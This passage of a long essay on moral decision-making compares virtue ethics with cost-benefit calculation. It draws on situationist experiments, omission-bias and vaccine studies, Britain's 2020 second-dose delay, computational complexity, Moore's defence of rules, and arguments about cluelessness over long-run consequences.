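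Another commenter replied that he probably wouldn't have become a vegan without months of applying explicit reasoning to his daily choices, because his ordinary moral sense went against it. People who followed the advice would therefore catch some mistakes, but they could also delay the kind of reform that Sidgwick wanted.

### Advice for people who are not virtuous

Critics have long complained that virtue ethicists offer no guidance about what to do. If a student wants to study music but her parents want her to study engineering, asking what Socrates would study doesn't help her. Hursthouse's rules help, because she can ask whether it would be feeble to give in or ungrateful to refuse. But she needs some judgement to answer, and people with poor judgement need advice most. The vegan commenter has this problem with his family. He wrote that they all value kindness but disagree about what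 it requires.

Virtue ethicists reply that other theories have the same difficulty. When medical ethics expanded in the 1960s and 1970s, more and more utilitarians and duty-based ethicists found that their opponents on controversial issues accepted the same general rules. The reply is fair, but a calculation at least helps people find the source of a disagreement. If one person thinks the novelist has a 10% chance of changing her mind and another thinks it is 50%, they know what to discuss, whereas people who simply see her situation differently may each decide that the other lacks wisdom.

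Another problem with Hursthouse's criterion is that a flawed person sometimes shouldn't do what a virtuous person would. The philosopher Robert Johnson gave the example of a habitual liar who keeps a record of his lies to help himself stop. An honest person would have no reason to keep one, but it seems right for the liar to. Similarly, a man who expects power to corrupt him has reason to adopt one of Yudkowsky's injunctions, even if someone with perfect judgement wouldn't need it.

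Hursthouse could answer that a virtuous person would advise the liar to keep his record. The liar would then have to find a virtuous adviser, or imagine one accurately. *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* points out that if most people have only traits tied to particular situations, we have little hope of reliably judging who is virtuous in general.

### The dime and the man in the doorway

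The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris argued in the late 1990s that most people's traits are like this. *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris 1998) opens with an experiment that the psychologists Alice Isen and Paula Levin published in 1972. They left a dime in the coin return slot of a shopping-plaza phone booth for some callers but not for others. As each caller came out, an assistant dropped a folder of papers in the caller's path. Of the 16 people who had found a dime, 14 helped pick up the papers, compared with 1 of the 25 who hadn't.

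Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, studied students at Princeton Theological Seminary. They asked each student to give a short talk, either on jobs for seminary students or on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a wounded man after two religious officials pass him by. An assistant then sent the student to another building to record the talk. He told some students they were late, told others to go right over, and told the rest they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned.

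Sixteen of the 40 students offered some kind of help. They included 5 of the 8 with time to spare (63%), 10 of the 22 in the middle group (45%) and 1 of the 10 who were late (10%). The topic of the talk made no statistically significant difference, and several times a student on his way to discuss the Good Samaritan stepped over the man.

The parable may still have had an effect. Among the students who were going to speak about it, 10 of 19 (53%) helped, compared with 6 of 21 (29%) among the others. With so few people, a difference of that size could be real and still not reach significance.

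Doris concluded that people typically lack the robust traits Aristotle described, which would show in very different situations. He accepts that they have local traits: a person might reliably help with dropped papers after finding a dime and reliably walk past after finding none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) explains that, in Harman and Doris's view, something as trivial as a dime would not decide whether a compassionate person helped. Their complaint was not simply that people behave badly.

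They also relied on an experiment in which people heard a crash and a woman's screams from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70% tried to help, compared with 7% of those who were with a stranger who ignored the noise. In Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, 65% of participants followed instructions to give another person what they believed were lethal electric shocks. Participants stopped almost at once in a version where two authority figures disagreed.

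### How well the challenge has lasted

The phone-booth dime study is the most awkward of these results for virtue ethicists, and the least secure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that it had replication problems, although many other studies of mood and helping found a similar pattern. *FORRT's Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping*, a page in an online atlas of replications, records a failed replication of Isen and Levin's follow-up study. Weyant and Clark (1976) found that people who came across a dime were no more likely than others to post an apparently lost letter.

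Bystanders also appear more willing to help outside the laboratory. Philpot and colleagues (2019) examined security-camera recordings of 219 aggressive incidents in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them. But most bystanders did not intervene. On average, 16 were present and fewer than 4 stepped in.

In *A plague on both your houses*, Alfano criticises both sides of the debate. He says the findings that most threatened virtue ethics were those in which people responded to things that aren't reasons, such as smells or subliminal cues, and that these findings have replicated poorly or not at all. But he thinks most virtue ethicists answered badly, by making their view untestable instead of challenging the evidence.

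Alfano accepts that situations matter. In research he cites, they accounted for 24–74% of the variation in people's behaviour, compared with 3–18% for personality traits. But the situational features that mattered included having a job to do and having a chance to deceive someone, which people might treat as reasons for acting, whether good or bad.

The late students may also have had a reason not to stop, since they knew that someone was waiting for them. Some seemed anxious after walking past the man, and Darley and Batson thought "conflict, rather than callousness" could explain why they didn't stop. Others said afterwards that they hadn't recognised, as they passed, that they had an ethical decision to make. This is a serious problem for virtue ethicists, because a practically wise person should notice such things, and one might hope to find people trained to do so at a seminary. But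 calculation would not have helped these students either, because they would have had to notice that the man might need help before they could estimate the value of stopping.

Some students helped too much. The man told anyone who stopped that he had taken his medicine and only needed to rest, but a few insisted on taking him for coffee or telling him about Christ, and he grew nervous that the next student would arrive. These helpers tended to have more orthodox religious beliefs. Darley and Batson hesitated to call their help inappropriate, but these students resemble Aristotle's well-meaning children, who have the right impulse but don't see what the other person needs.

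Virtue ethicists most often reply that virtue is rare, as Plato and Aristotle both believed. If so, experiments on ordinary people can't refute an account of how people ought to be, but the account is less useful to most people unless partial virtue is worth having. The philosopher Robert Adams argues that it is, and that "frail and fragmentary" traits can still be virtues. He has to give up the idea that practical wisdom is central to every virtue, and other virtue ethicists think that is too much to give up.

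### Is virtue easier than calculation?

Virtue requires less calculation at the moment of decision, because someone with enough practice can answer her friend without listing options or assigning probabilities. Other people can also rely on her more easily, because she doesn't work out the results each time she could lie.

But a virtuous person needs years of preparation, with decent teachers and varied experience, and feelings that mostly agree with her judgement. Much of this is outside her control. Someone who calculates can be cold or envious and still get a sum right, and another person can check the figures. Full virtue, with good judgement and good motives in every kind of situation, is probably harder for people than rough calculation. Even without the dime study, the experiments give little reason to think that many people achieve it.

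Partial virtue is more realistic, but people need to know which situations theirs covers. A woman may be good at telling friends hard truths because she has often done it and seen how they took it, but still be a poor judge of whether to close a factory. She has good reason to trust her judgement in the first case and to look for rules, advice or figures in the second. She can also make good judgement easier by changing her circumstances. The students in Darley and Batson's study, for example, might have been more likely to stop and help if they had had more time.

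## The case for more calculation

People can get better at telling friends hard truths through practice, but nobody gets that kind of practice at slowing climate change or choosing among thousands of charities. Some psychologists and philosophers conclude that people's worst moral mistakes come from weighing results too little. They can accept that an employee shouldn't calculate before answering her boss and still think most of us should calculate more.

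### Automatic and manual

Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist and philosopher, compares the mind to a camera in *A New Science of Morality, Part 2* (2010). His camera has automatic settings for portraits, landscapes and sports, which are quick and usually work because the manufacturer could foresee those situations. If he wants someone off to one side and out of focus in low light, he has to use manual mode, which is slow and easy to get wrong but can in principle do anything. Greene likens moral intuitions to the automatic settings and conscious reasoning to manual mode, though he admits that the brain doesn't divide this neatly.

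Greene doesn't think either is better in general. Automatic settings work well when evolution, culture or personal experience has trained them. An animal inherits a fear of its predators, people who have never met a Nazi recoil from a swastika, and a child learns not to touch a hot stove. But that training doesn't prepare people for new problems. Technology now lets them bomb or help strangers on the other side of the world, and groups with different moral intuitions have to deal with each other. He says no culture has learned by trial and error how to stop global warming, because "we're on trial number one".

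Greene thinks intuitions can be too weak or too strong. Most people would call a man a monster if he let a child drown in front of him to save an expensive suit. They are much easier on a man who buys the suit when the same money could save a child abroad. Greene suspects they underreact to the second man. He thinks people overreact when they object to a doctor giving a lethal drug to a suffering patient who wants to die, but would let the doctor withdraw that patient's life support. He offers these judgments as opinions, not scientific facts.

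Heiner drew nearly the opposite lesson from Greene's about unfamiliar situations, because people who can't predict their surroundings make more mistakes. Greene therefore has to show that unfamiliarity impairs reasoning less than intuition. This is plausible for global warming, where scientists have years to take measurements and correct one another, but less so for a strange emergency, when there is no time to find anything out.

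Singer took the argument further in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005). Most people would divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people to a track with one, but would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it. Greene had found signs that emotion explains the difference, and Singer thinks philosophers should stop looking for a principle that justifies it. For most of our evolutionary past, people could only attack each other at close range, so they evolved a strong reaction to pushing someone but not to flipping a switch. Singer thinks it doesn't matter morally whether a way of killing existed a million years ago. He concludes that a moral theory doesn't have to match our intuitions, which would weaken objections based on cases like the sheriff who hangs an innocent man.

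Singer accepts that brain scans alone can't prove any moral view. He also needs a reason to trust the judgement that five deaths are worse than one, since evolution may have shaped that judgement too.

### Rules outside their range

The psychologist Jonathan Baron (1994), in *Nonconsequentialist decisions*, focuses more on how people learn rules. Students who learn that the area of a parallelogram is its base times its height often use the formula on shapes it doesn't fit, because they never understood why it works. Baron thinks people misapply moral rules for a similar reason. After a boy beats up his little brother, a parent tells him not to hurt people, but the parent may say nothing when he merely fails to help someone. As an adult, he may use the rule to oppose a vaccination law or a fuel tax that harms a few people and helps many more. A teacher can easily correct the mistake in geometry,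 but the moral mistake is harder to correct because people become committed to their moral rules.

In one of Baron's experiments, people awarded more compensation to someone blinded by a restaurant's poor hygiene than to someone blinded by a mosquito. A third party was paying, and neither victim knew the cause. In another, people set penalties for a company whose product had harmed someone. A higher penalty would either make the company improve its products or make it stop selling this one, which would leave only less safe products on the market. Most people, including a group of judges, chose the same penalty in both cases.

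Baron and a colleague also asked people about a 100% tax on gasoline to reduce global warming. Only 39% would vote for it, but 48% of those who would vote against it thought it would do more good than harm. Of this last group, 85% said the tax was unfair and 75% said it would hurt some people.

It is less clear that they made a mistake. Ross would say that unfairness can be a good reason to vote against something useful. Baron answers that people deciding which rules to support should set aside the moral rules they already hold and consider only how well each rule would help people get what they want. A girl whose vaccine is less dangerous than the disease should want others to follow a rule that gets her vaccinated. The argument is strong when the same person bears the risk and gets the benefit, but it is weaker for the fuel tax, because a driver who would lose by the tax is not the person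 it helps.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2013), in *Is Deontology a Heuristic?*, considers whether duty-based ethics as a whole is a heuristic, a mental shortcut that usually works but sometimes gives the wrong answer. Heuristics sometimes mislead people about facts. Most people guess that a few pages of a novel contain more words ending in "ing" than words with "n" as the second-to-last letter. This is impossible, since every word ending in "ing" has "n" as its second-to-last letter, but "ing" words come to mind more easily. A rule against harming people might similarly be a shortcut that usually leads to the best results but misleads people in unusual cases.

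Anyone can check the claim about "ing" words by counting, but moral judgements have no similar test. Sunstein therefore says that only a moral argument, not psychology, could show duty-based ethics to be wrong. Someone who believes in duties could even argue that adding up results is the shortcut, because it usually leads people to respect one another's rights.

### A vaccine that sometimes kills

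Baron's best-known evidence concerns omission bias, the tendency to prefer a harmful omission to a less harmful act. In 1990, Ilana Ritov and Baron asked people to imagine that a flu epidemic would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and that a vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children itself. They asked for the highest vaccine death rate at which people would still vaccinate their own child.

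A parent who only wants the child to survive should accept any vaccine death rate below 10 in 10,000. Most people set their limit well below 9, and the average among them was about 5. If a parent with a limit of 5 refuses a vaccine that kills 6 in 10,000, the child faces a risk of 10 in 10,000 instead, which is two-thirds higher. People showed the same reluctance when they imagined making policy for large numbers of children.

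Omission bias may affect real decisions. MPR News' *Psychological biases play a part in vaccination decisions* (2015) reports that parents who objected to the DPT vaccine, which protects against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, would accept an average of only 2.4 deaths per 10,000 from the imaginary vaccine. For *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues sent surveys to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Baron says the bias correlated with mothers' resistance to vaccination. But parents who already distrusted vaccines may have distrusted the imaginary one too, so the correlation doesn't show that omission bias caused their resistance.

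In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Connolly and Reb challenge the evidence that omission bias makes parents reluctant to vaccinate. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). The effect was stronger when people judged how wrong or blameworthy someone was than when they made decisions, and some tests suggested publication bias. Omission bias is probably real, but the evidence is weaker for decisions, which matter most to Baron's argument.

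Some people may also have a moral reason for their answers. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) reports that the bias shrank sharply when people learned that the children killed by the vaccine would have died of the flu anyway, so that vaccination left nobody worse off. In the original case, an official who orders vaccination saves some children but kills others who would have lived, and Kant or Anscombe might think that difference important. But it does little to excuse a parent who is deciding for one child and chooses the larger risk. The bias largely disappeared when Baron gave people a Golden Rule argument like the one about the girl who would want the vaccine.

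### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Another common complaint is that people pay too little attention to how many they can help. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what their households would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. Some read that the plan would save 2,000 birds, others 20,000 and others 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Daniel Kahneman and others suggested that the answers varied so little because people picture a single bird soaked in oil and put a price on how it makes them feel.

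The survey also described the three numbers as much less than 1%, less than 1%, and about 2% of the bird population, so people may have thought all three were small. The economist Richard Carson reviewed other surveys in 1997 and found that people usually offer more for a larger benefit. But people who offer only a little more for a hundred times as many birds may still be giving the number very little weight.

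People may also give more to one person they can picture than to a large group. In a 2007 study by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, people who had just earned $5 could donate some of it to Save the Children. They gave an average of $2.38 after reading about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, but only $1.14 after reading statistics about hunger in Africa. In a related experiment, the researchers told people about this identified-victim effect before they gave. Gifts to the girl fell and gifts to the larger group did not rise, so people became more consistent but less generous.

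The identified-victim effect may be small or absent. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the study with about 1,000 people and reported in 2023 that they did not find the effect.

There is better evidence that donors overlook large differences between charities. The philosopher Toby Ord compared 108 health programmes in poor countries, using published estimates of how much healthy life each one adds per dollar. The best programme was about 60 times as cost-effective as the median and about 15,000 times as cost-effective as the worst. Caviola, Schubert and colleagues asked ordinary Americans and experts how much more the best poverty charities achieve than average ones. The typical answer was 1.5 times as much among ordinary Americans and 100 times as much among experts.

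But the estimates can contain large errors. In 2011 the charity evaluator GiveWell found mistakes in a deworming figure from the collection Ord used. They had made the treatment look nearly 100 times as cost-effective as it should have. The programmes at the top of such a ranking are also the most likely to have been overestimated. Even so, if the best programme is only 10 times as cost-effective as the median, moving $100 from the median programme to the best one does as much extra good as giving the median programme another $900.

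### One dose for twice as many people

British officials had to make a calculation of this kind in December 2020, when COVID-19 was spreading quickly and vaccine was scarce. In the main trial of the Pfizer vaccine, people got their second dose three weeks after the first. On 30 December, the officials took their vaccination committee's advice and decided to delay the second dose until up to 12 weeks after the first, so that more people could have a first dose sooner.

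The reasoning is easy to reproduce. In the trial, two doses of the Pfizer vaccine prevented about 95% of cases. A clinic with 1,000 doses could give two each to 500 people, which would be as good as fully protecting 475 of them, or one each to 1,000 people. Which option prevents more cases depends on how well one dose works, as the table shows.

| Protection from one dose | 500 people with two doses | 1,000 people with one dose |
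|---|---|---|
| 90% | 475 protected | 900 protected |
| 70% | 475 protected | 700 protected |
| 52% | 475 protected | 520 protected |
| 31% | 475 protected | 310 protected |

One dose is better if it gives more than 47.5% protection. The trial found 52% protection between the two doses, but that figure included the first days, before the vaccine could work. Excluding those days, the committee estimated about 90%. The officials could therefore have overestimated the protection by a wide margin and still made the right choice.

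Critics had serious objections. Pfizer said it had no data showing that protection from one dose lasted beyond three weeks. American regulators said it was premature to change the schedule without such evidence. Some scientists feared that having many partly protected people would help the virus evolve resistance. The British Medical Association, which represents doctors, said it was unfair to cancel second appointments that elderly patients were already counting on. The calculation in the table does not include this last objection.

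Later evidence mostly supported the delay. Helen Parry and colleagues found that, among people over 80, the peak antibody response to the Pfizer vaccine was 3.5 times as high after a 12-week gap between doses as after a three-week gap, although another part of the immune response was weaker. Natsuko Imai and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the delay had prevented about 10,000 deaths in England by September 2021. They used a model because nobody could observe how many people would have died under the original schedule.

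One dose was less effective at preventing symptoms than the committee had hoped. In a study of the Pfizer and AstraZeneca vaccines together, it was about 49% effective against the Alpha variant, barely above the break-even point, and 31% effective against the later Delta variant. It protected people much better against severe illness, which mattered more. When Delta spread in May 2021, officials shortened the gap between doses to eight weeks for people over 50 and others at high risk.

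### Does cost-benefit analysis pass its own test?

The officials had one main outcome to consider and trial data about it. The psychologists Will Bennis, Douglas Medin and Daniel Bartels argued in 2010 that many moral choices are too open-ended for cost-benefit analysis, which puts the good and bad effects of each option on a common scale. They thought such analysis often fails by its own standard, because people who follow moral rules sometimes get better results.

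They objected to experiments that rest on what they called closed-world assumptions, in which the researcher decides which facts matter and assumes that participants agree. Someone who refuses to push the man off the footbridge may doubt that his body would stop a trolley, whatever the researcher says. If so, refusing is not a mistake given how she understands the situation. Such experiments also make analysis look easier than it is, because nobody outside a laboratory gives people a complete list of options and probabilities.

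Their follow-up, *Perspectives on the Ecology of Decision Modes*, mentions evolution, culture and personal experience, the same three sources of learning as Greene. Greene stresses what these sources can't prepare us for, while the follow-up stresses that an analyst often lacks the information about costs and benefits that people have gained from them.

Max Bazerman and Greene's *In Favor of Clear Thinking* (2010) was a reply to the original article. They said their opponents were attacking a crude form of analysis. In their view, a wise analysis counts fairness, precedents, unintended effects and the moral rules themselves, and if its inputs are biased, people should look for better ones. They also argued that people can't avoid putting a price on life by refusing to discuss it, because every decision about how much to spend on safety sets one.

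Bazerman and Greene also described an experiment about a cancer drug that sells for $3 a pill. In one case, a company raised the price to $9. In the other, a company sold the drug to another firm, knowing that the firm would charge $15. People who saw only one case were harsher on the company that raised the price itself, but people who compared the two thought the sale was worse.

Bazerman and Greene take the direct comparison to show what people think on reflection. Bartels (2008) had similarly found in experiments that when people judged two options together, their approval depended on the total harm and not on whether someone did the harm or merely allowed it. But two prices shown side by side are easy to compare, which may lead people to overlook something harder to measure.

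Bennis and colleagues answered that a complete and unbiased analysis is impossible. An incomplete one can still be useful, as a sample can be for estimating a population, but only if it is unbiased. Many studies they had reviewed gave reasons to doubt that it would be. They also saw a danger in letting an analysis count everything, because someone who can add fairness or precedent after seeing what people chose can explain any choice.

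Baron answers in *Moral rules* (2011) that several studies had asked people which option would have the best results, all things considered, and people admitted that they preferred a different one. So they can't all have been thinking of extra consequences that the researchers had missed. Baron agrees that a good analysis sometimes favours a simple rule, for much the same reason as Yudkowsky. A would-be terrorist should remember how many past terrorists were just as sure and obviously wrong.

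Each side accused the other of having no evidence that its method generally works better, and both were partly right. The vaccine decision is one success for calculation, but a critic could cite an equally famous failure. A fair test would choose many decisions before anyone knew their outcomes, then track the results.

### Choosing what to calculate

Kaufman suggests a compromise in *Commonsense Good, Creative Good*, his essay about the vegan's restaurant review. He thinks people should be honest, kind and cooperative in daily life without worrying about the distant effects of minor decisions. They should pick out the few decisions likely to matter most, such as which problems to work on and where to give money, and try hard to find out what would do the most good. Common sense gives little help with these decisions, because by its standards teaching in a poor school, being a therapist in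 a jail and managing a food pantry are equally good. Kaufman recommends reading widely, talking to people who have made similar decisions and staying open to new evidence.

Kaufman's division is close to Greene's, but Kaufman sorts decisions by how much they matter and Greene by how familiar they are. Whether to leave an unhappy marriage, for example, is a large decision for a couple and their children, but also a familiar one, because people have faced it for centuries. *Neurons and normativity* (Dale, 2020) criticises Greene's idea of an unfamiliar problem, and the footbridge case shows how hard that idea is to apply. Hardly anyone has had to decide whether to push a man in front of a trolley, but Singer says that people react strongly to the case because our ancestors often faced violence at close range. If that makes the case familiar, Greene's advice would be to trust the intuition against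 pushing.

The size of a decision is easier to judge, at least roughly. People can ask how many others it affects, how long the effects will last and whether they can reverse it. But a large decision may involve many small ones, as the commenter who became a vegan pointed out. People can avoid most of the work of calculating each small decision if they calculate once to choose a general policy, such as giving a tenth of their income to a certain charity, and then stop reconsidering it every day.

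The danger in Kaufman's advice depends on the decision, because bias is not always worst in large ones. A donor who compares two malaria charities usually has little to gain from either answer. A graduate who calculates that she can do the most good in the well-paid job she already wanted has more reason to check her figures. A man who thinks his country needs him to take power is making a much larger decision than either of them, and Yudkowsky would trust his reasoning least. A decision's importance is a good reason to spend time on it, but not to trust one's own conclusion.

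The vaccine decision was very large, but officials announced their reasoning, outside experts could criticize it, and new data led to a change within five months. Someone who secretly calculates that a fraud would do enormous good has none of these protections. Kaufman's examples mostly avoid this problem, because they involve choosing among things that ordinary decency already allows. One could limit calculation to such choices and forbid people to use it to justify breaking ordinary moral rules. But a strict limit might have ruled out the vaccine delay, because the British officials cancelled appointments that elderly patients had been promised.

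## Whether anyone can work out the consequences

The officials who delayed the second vaccine dose had two schedules to compare and one main outcome to count. Most moral choices involve more options, and an option's effect often depends on which others people combine it with. Even someone who knew every relevant fact might have too many combinations to work through, and nobody knows them all, as Hooker pointed out when he listed what calculating expected value requires. More computing power would help with the combinations but would not supply the missing facts.

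### Too many combinations

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, introduces the problem with a salad bar. Suppose it has 30 ingredients and you want the best-tasting salad. If each ingredient added a fixed amount of pleasure, you could walk along the bar once and take everything you liked. But you may love both sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple and find them disgusting together. If any combination might taste better or worse than its ingredients suggest, the only sure method is to consider every possible salad. Two ingredients allow three salads, three allow seven, and n allow 2^n − 1, so 30 allow 1,073,741,823. Considering one salad per second would take about 34 years.

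Thinking faster helps less than one might expect, because each extra ingredient doubles the work. Someone who could imagine a billion salads per second would finish a bar of 30 ingredients in about a second and a bar of 50 in 13 days. A bar of 60 would take about 37 years. (Stenseke's preprint gives 37 billion years, which is an arithmetical slip.)

Computer scientists call a problem of size n tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and intractable if it grows faster than any such power, as 2^n does. When n is 60, n³ is 216,000, while 2^n is more than a billion billion.

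Moral choices can have the same structure. Suppose a woman has 30 things she could do this year, such as lending her brother money, moving her mother into her house and taking on a demanding job. She might do any one of these well, but doing two together could make everyone miserable. She would have to compare over a billion combinations to find the one with the best results, even if she could predict the results of each perfectly.

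Stenseke finds that most of the problems that duty-based ethics and virtue ethics pose are intractable too, especially for anyone who wants to satisfy either theory perfectly. For duty-based ethics, the difficulties come from applying very general rules, allowing for other people's strategies, and working out what a set of rules logically implies. For virtue ethics, they come from learning, which may require an impossible number of examples. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, whichever theory their designers choose.

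These results mostly concern exact solutions to the hardest cases of a problem. Nobody has to find the best possible salad, and a person who walks along the bar once, avoiding combinations she already dislikes, will probably eat well. Some methods also need much less computation than others in ordinary cases. The employee who has resolved not to lie to her boss only has to notice that an answer would be a lie. So critics can't fairly complain that consequentialism alone has an ideal nobody can reach, but they can still argue that simple rules need less computation in daily life.

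### Seeing widely or seeing far

People who can't consider everything have to decide what to leave out. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) models that decision mathematically. It builds on the economist Herbert Simon's theory of bounded rationality, which holds that people reason as well as they can with limited time, information and mental capacity.

In the model, a person can simplify in two ways. She can lump people together and ignore some of the links between them. The number of separate people or groups she keeps track of, plus the number of links, is the breadth of her thinking, b. She can also stop looking after a certain number of steps into the future, and that number is the depth of her thinking, H. The cost of thinking is

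cost = αb + βbH^p

α is the effort of representing each person, group or link, and β is the effort of following it forward in time. The exponent p, which is at least 1, determines how quickly the effort rises as she looks further ahead.

Suppose α, β and p are all 1 and her budget is 1,200. She can look 11 steps ahead with a breadth of 100, but only 5 with a breadth of 200 and 2 with a breadth of 400. Having to trade breadth for foresight is a problem for a utilitarian, who is supposed to count everyone affected, at all times. The formula also understates the difficulty, because it leaves out the computation needed to search through combinations of acts, which was the problem in the salad bar example.

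Kanwal and colleagues illustrate the danger of not looking far enough ahead with an imaginary online community of five people. Two are extremists, two are moderates, and a go-between connects the two pairs. Polarisation spreads from the extremists to the moderates through the go-between. A moderator can sanction any of the five, once, at the start. A sanction makes that person less polarised immediately but also resentful, and the resentment fades slowly. The table gives the total value of three choices, and values closer to zero are better.

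| How far ahead the moderator looks | Sanction nobody | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the extremists and the go-between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | −0.765 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 steps | −1.304 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| Indefinitely | −1.348 | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks 2 steps ahead will sanction the go-between as well as the extremists, because this quickly stops polarisation from spreading, but one who looks 10 steps ahead will leave the go-between alone because he sees that the man's resentment reaches everybody. The moderator who looks only 2 steps ahead loses about 0.32 in the long run. A moderator with too little breadth can lose the same amount. If he treats the extremists and the go-between as a single group, he has to sanction all of them or none, however far ahead he looks.

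The numbers in the example were chosen rather than measured, so it shows that looking only a short way ahead can reverse a decision, but not how often it does. Even in this example, the short-sighted moderator does much better than one who does nothing.

The paper also uses the model to compare moral theories. In it, act-utilitarians consider many people at moderate depth. Duty-based theories save effort by ruling out some acts before anyone compares the rest. Virtue ethicists don't look ahead and rely on responses they learned earlier. The paper calls this mapping "deliberately schematic", and virtue ethicists would certainly reject their part of it, since you can't tell a friend the truth about her novel wisely without thinking about how she will react. The mapping also treats every theory as a shortcut to the same total of welfare, though Kant and Anscombe did not think they were approximating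 any total.

Unlike real people, the moderator in the model knows exactly how polarisation and resentment spread. Without that knowledge, he could predict 10 steps ahead and get every step wrong.

### Moore's case for keeping the rules

The British philosopher Moore (1903), in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of his book *Principia Ethica*, accepted the act-consequentialist standard but argued that people know too little to identify their duty by it. A person would have to know all the effects that every alternative would have throughout an infinite future, including alternatives that never occurred to her, and how good or bad each effect was. Moore concluded that "we never have any reason to suppose that an action is our duty".

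Moore thought ethics might still manage the humbler task of showing that one of a few obvious alternatives will probably have better results than the others. But even this requires assuming that an act's distant effects will not usually reverse the balance of its near ones. He suggested that they might not, because an act's effects seem to spread out and weaken until, in most cases, "it will be all the same a hundred years hence". He insisted that somebody needed to prove this and admitted that nobody had.

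Moore thought that if the assumption is true, people could defend some familiar rules, such as those against murder and theft and those for industry and keeping promises. He argued that in every known society people strongly want to live and to own things. Where murder is common, they protect themselves in time they could have spent on something better. These rules help preserve civilised society, and hardly anything very good can exist without it, whatever one thinks the greatest goods are.

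Moore was sure that breaking such a rule would sometimes have better results, but he thought nobody should ever do it. If keeping the rule is best in a large majority of cases, it is probably best in this one, and a person's contrary judgement is too unreliable to outweigh that probability. She will usually be biased too, since the question tends to arise when she wants something the rule forbids. Even if she is right, other people will notice what her act has in common with ordinary wrongdoing and miss the special circumstances that justified it. She may also find it easier to approve of the next exception.

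This is an early version of the argument that Heiner later put into a formula, and like Heiner's, it doesn't justify never making an exception. A householder with a murderer at the door, for example, has very good evidence that his case is unusual.

Moore also limited his advice to rules that are both useful and generally practised. He thought it very doubtful that one person does any good by abstaining from certain kinds of theft where they are normal. Alexander reached a similar view when he asked whether a norm was already working, whereas Hooker's ideal code can bind people even when those around them ignore it. Moore doubted that anyone could show a proposed new rule to be useful, and he thought the usefulness of some existing rules, such as those about chastity, depended on feelings that might change.

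Where no established rule applies, Moore told people to think directly about how good or bad the effects of their acts would be, and how likely. He thought they should usually aim at goods for themselves and those close to them, because people are better at getting what they care about and nearer goods are more certain. He therefore used people's ignorance of consequences to argue against both clever exceptions to rules and ambitious attempts to help strangers. Singer or Kaufman could reply that people now have measurements Moore lacked. For example, a donor in London can find out roughly how many deaths a thousand bed nets prevent in Malawi.

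### How forecasts fade

Moore observed that people usually think they have acted rationally if they have secured a balance of good over the next few days, months or years. He thought nobody would act on a forecast that extended more than a few centuries ahead.

Predictions become less reliable as they depend on more steps. Suppose you tell your friend the truth about her novel because you expect her to keep her job, write a better book, find a publisher and be glad of your advice. Each step depends on the one before. If you have a 90% chance of being right about each step, your chance of being right about all of them is 59% for five steps, 35% for ten and 12% for twenty. At 80% per step, the chance for ten is 11%.

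Some consequences stay predictable for longer than others. A doctor who cures a child of malaria can be fairly confident that the child will be alive in twenty years, because that prediction relies on one well-measured regularity rather than a chain of guesses. She has no such basis for predicting what the child will do as an adult, or what the child's grandchildren will do. Officials could check their estimates of vaccine protection within months, but nobody can yet check a forecast of what a donation made today will have achieved by 2200.

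If an act's effects eventually stop, its distant benefits shrink in expected value and people can concentrate on the near ones, as Moore hoped. But if the effects continue and people can no longer tell whether they are good or bad, the near effects may be a small part of the total.

### A drop in the ocean

James Lenman argued in 2000 that acts keep having large effects. Many important acts, such as killing or saving someone or having a child, change who will be alive in later generations, and so change what people do then. Many trivial acts also have some influence on who is born. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) summarises his conclusion that the foreseeable consequences of such acts are "a drop in the ocean". On this argument, if consequentialism requires people to do what has the best results overall, they have no idea which acts it requires.

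Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, explains how a trivial act could matter so much. In her example, she helps an old lady across the road. This delays both of them by a few seconds, and they slightly delay other pedestrians and drivers. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds will almost certainly mean that a different sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born and has different descendants. Greaves thinks the number of people whose identity depends on her act will grow with each generation, so she rejects Moore's suggestion that its effects fade.

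Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to argue that although most of an act's good and bad effects cancel out, what remains grows with the number of effects. Suppose an act has n independent later effects, each equally likely to add or subtract 1 unit of value. The average size of the total, ignoring its sign, grows with the square root of n. It is about 8 units for 100 effects, about 80 for 10,000 and about 800 for a million. If helping the old lady is worth 1 unit in itself, that unit will hardly influence whether the act turns out well overall. Greaves accepts that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that it will.

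But she denies that this makes the decision difficult. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but so might not helping her. She has no more reason to expect one than the other, so the two possibilities cancel out when she compares the expected values of the options, leaving only the foreseeable benefit to the old lady. She calls this kind of uncertainty simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

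This reply works only for consequentialists who judge acts by their expected results. Bales defended versions that judge acts by their actual results, and on those versions roughly half of all kind acts of this sort may be wrong. People could still use expected value as a decision procedure, but they could not do what Bales had hoped, which was to use the standard to check their rules of thumb.

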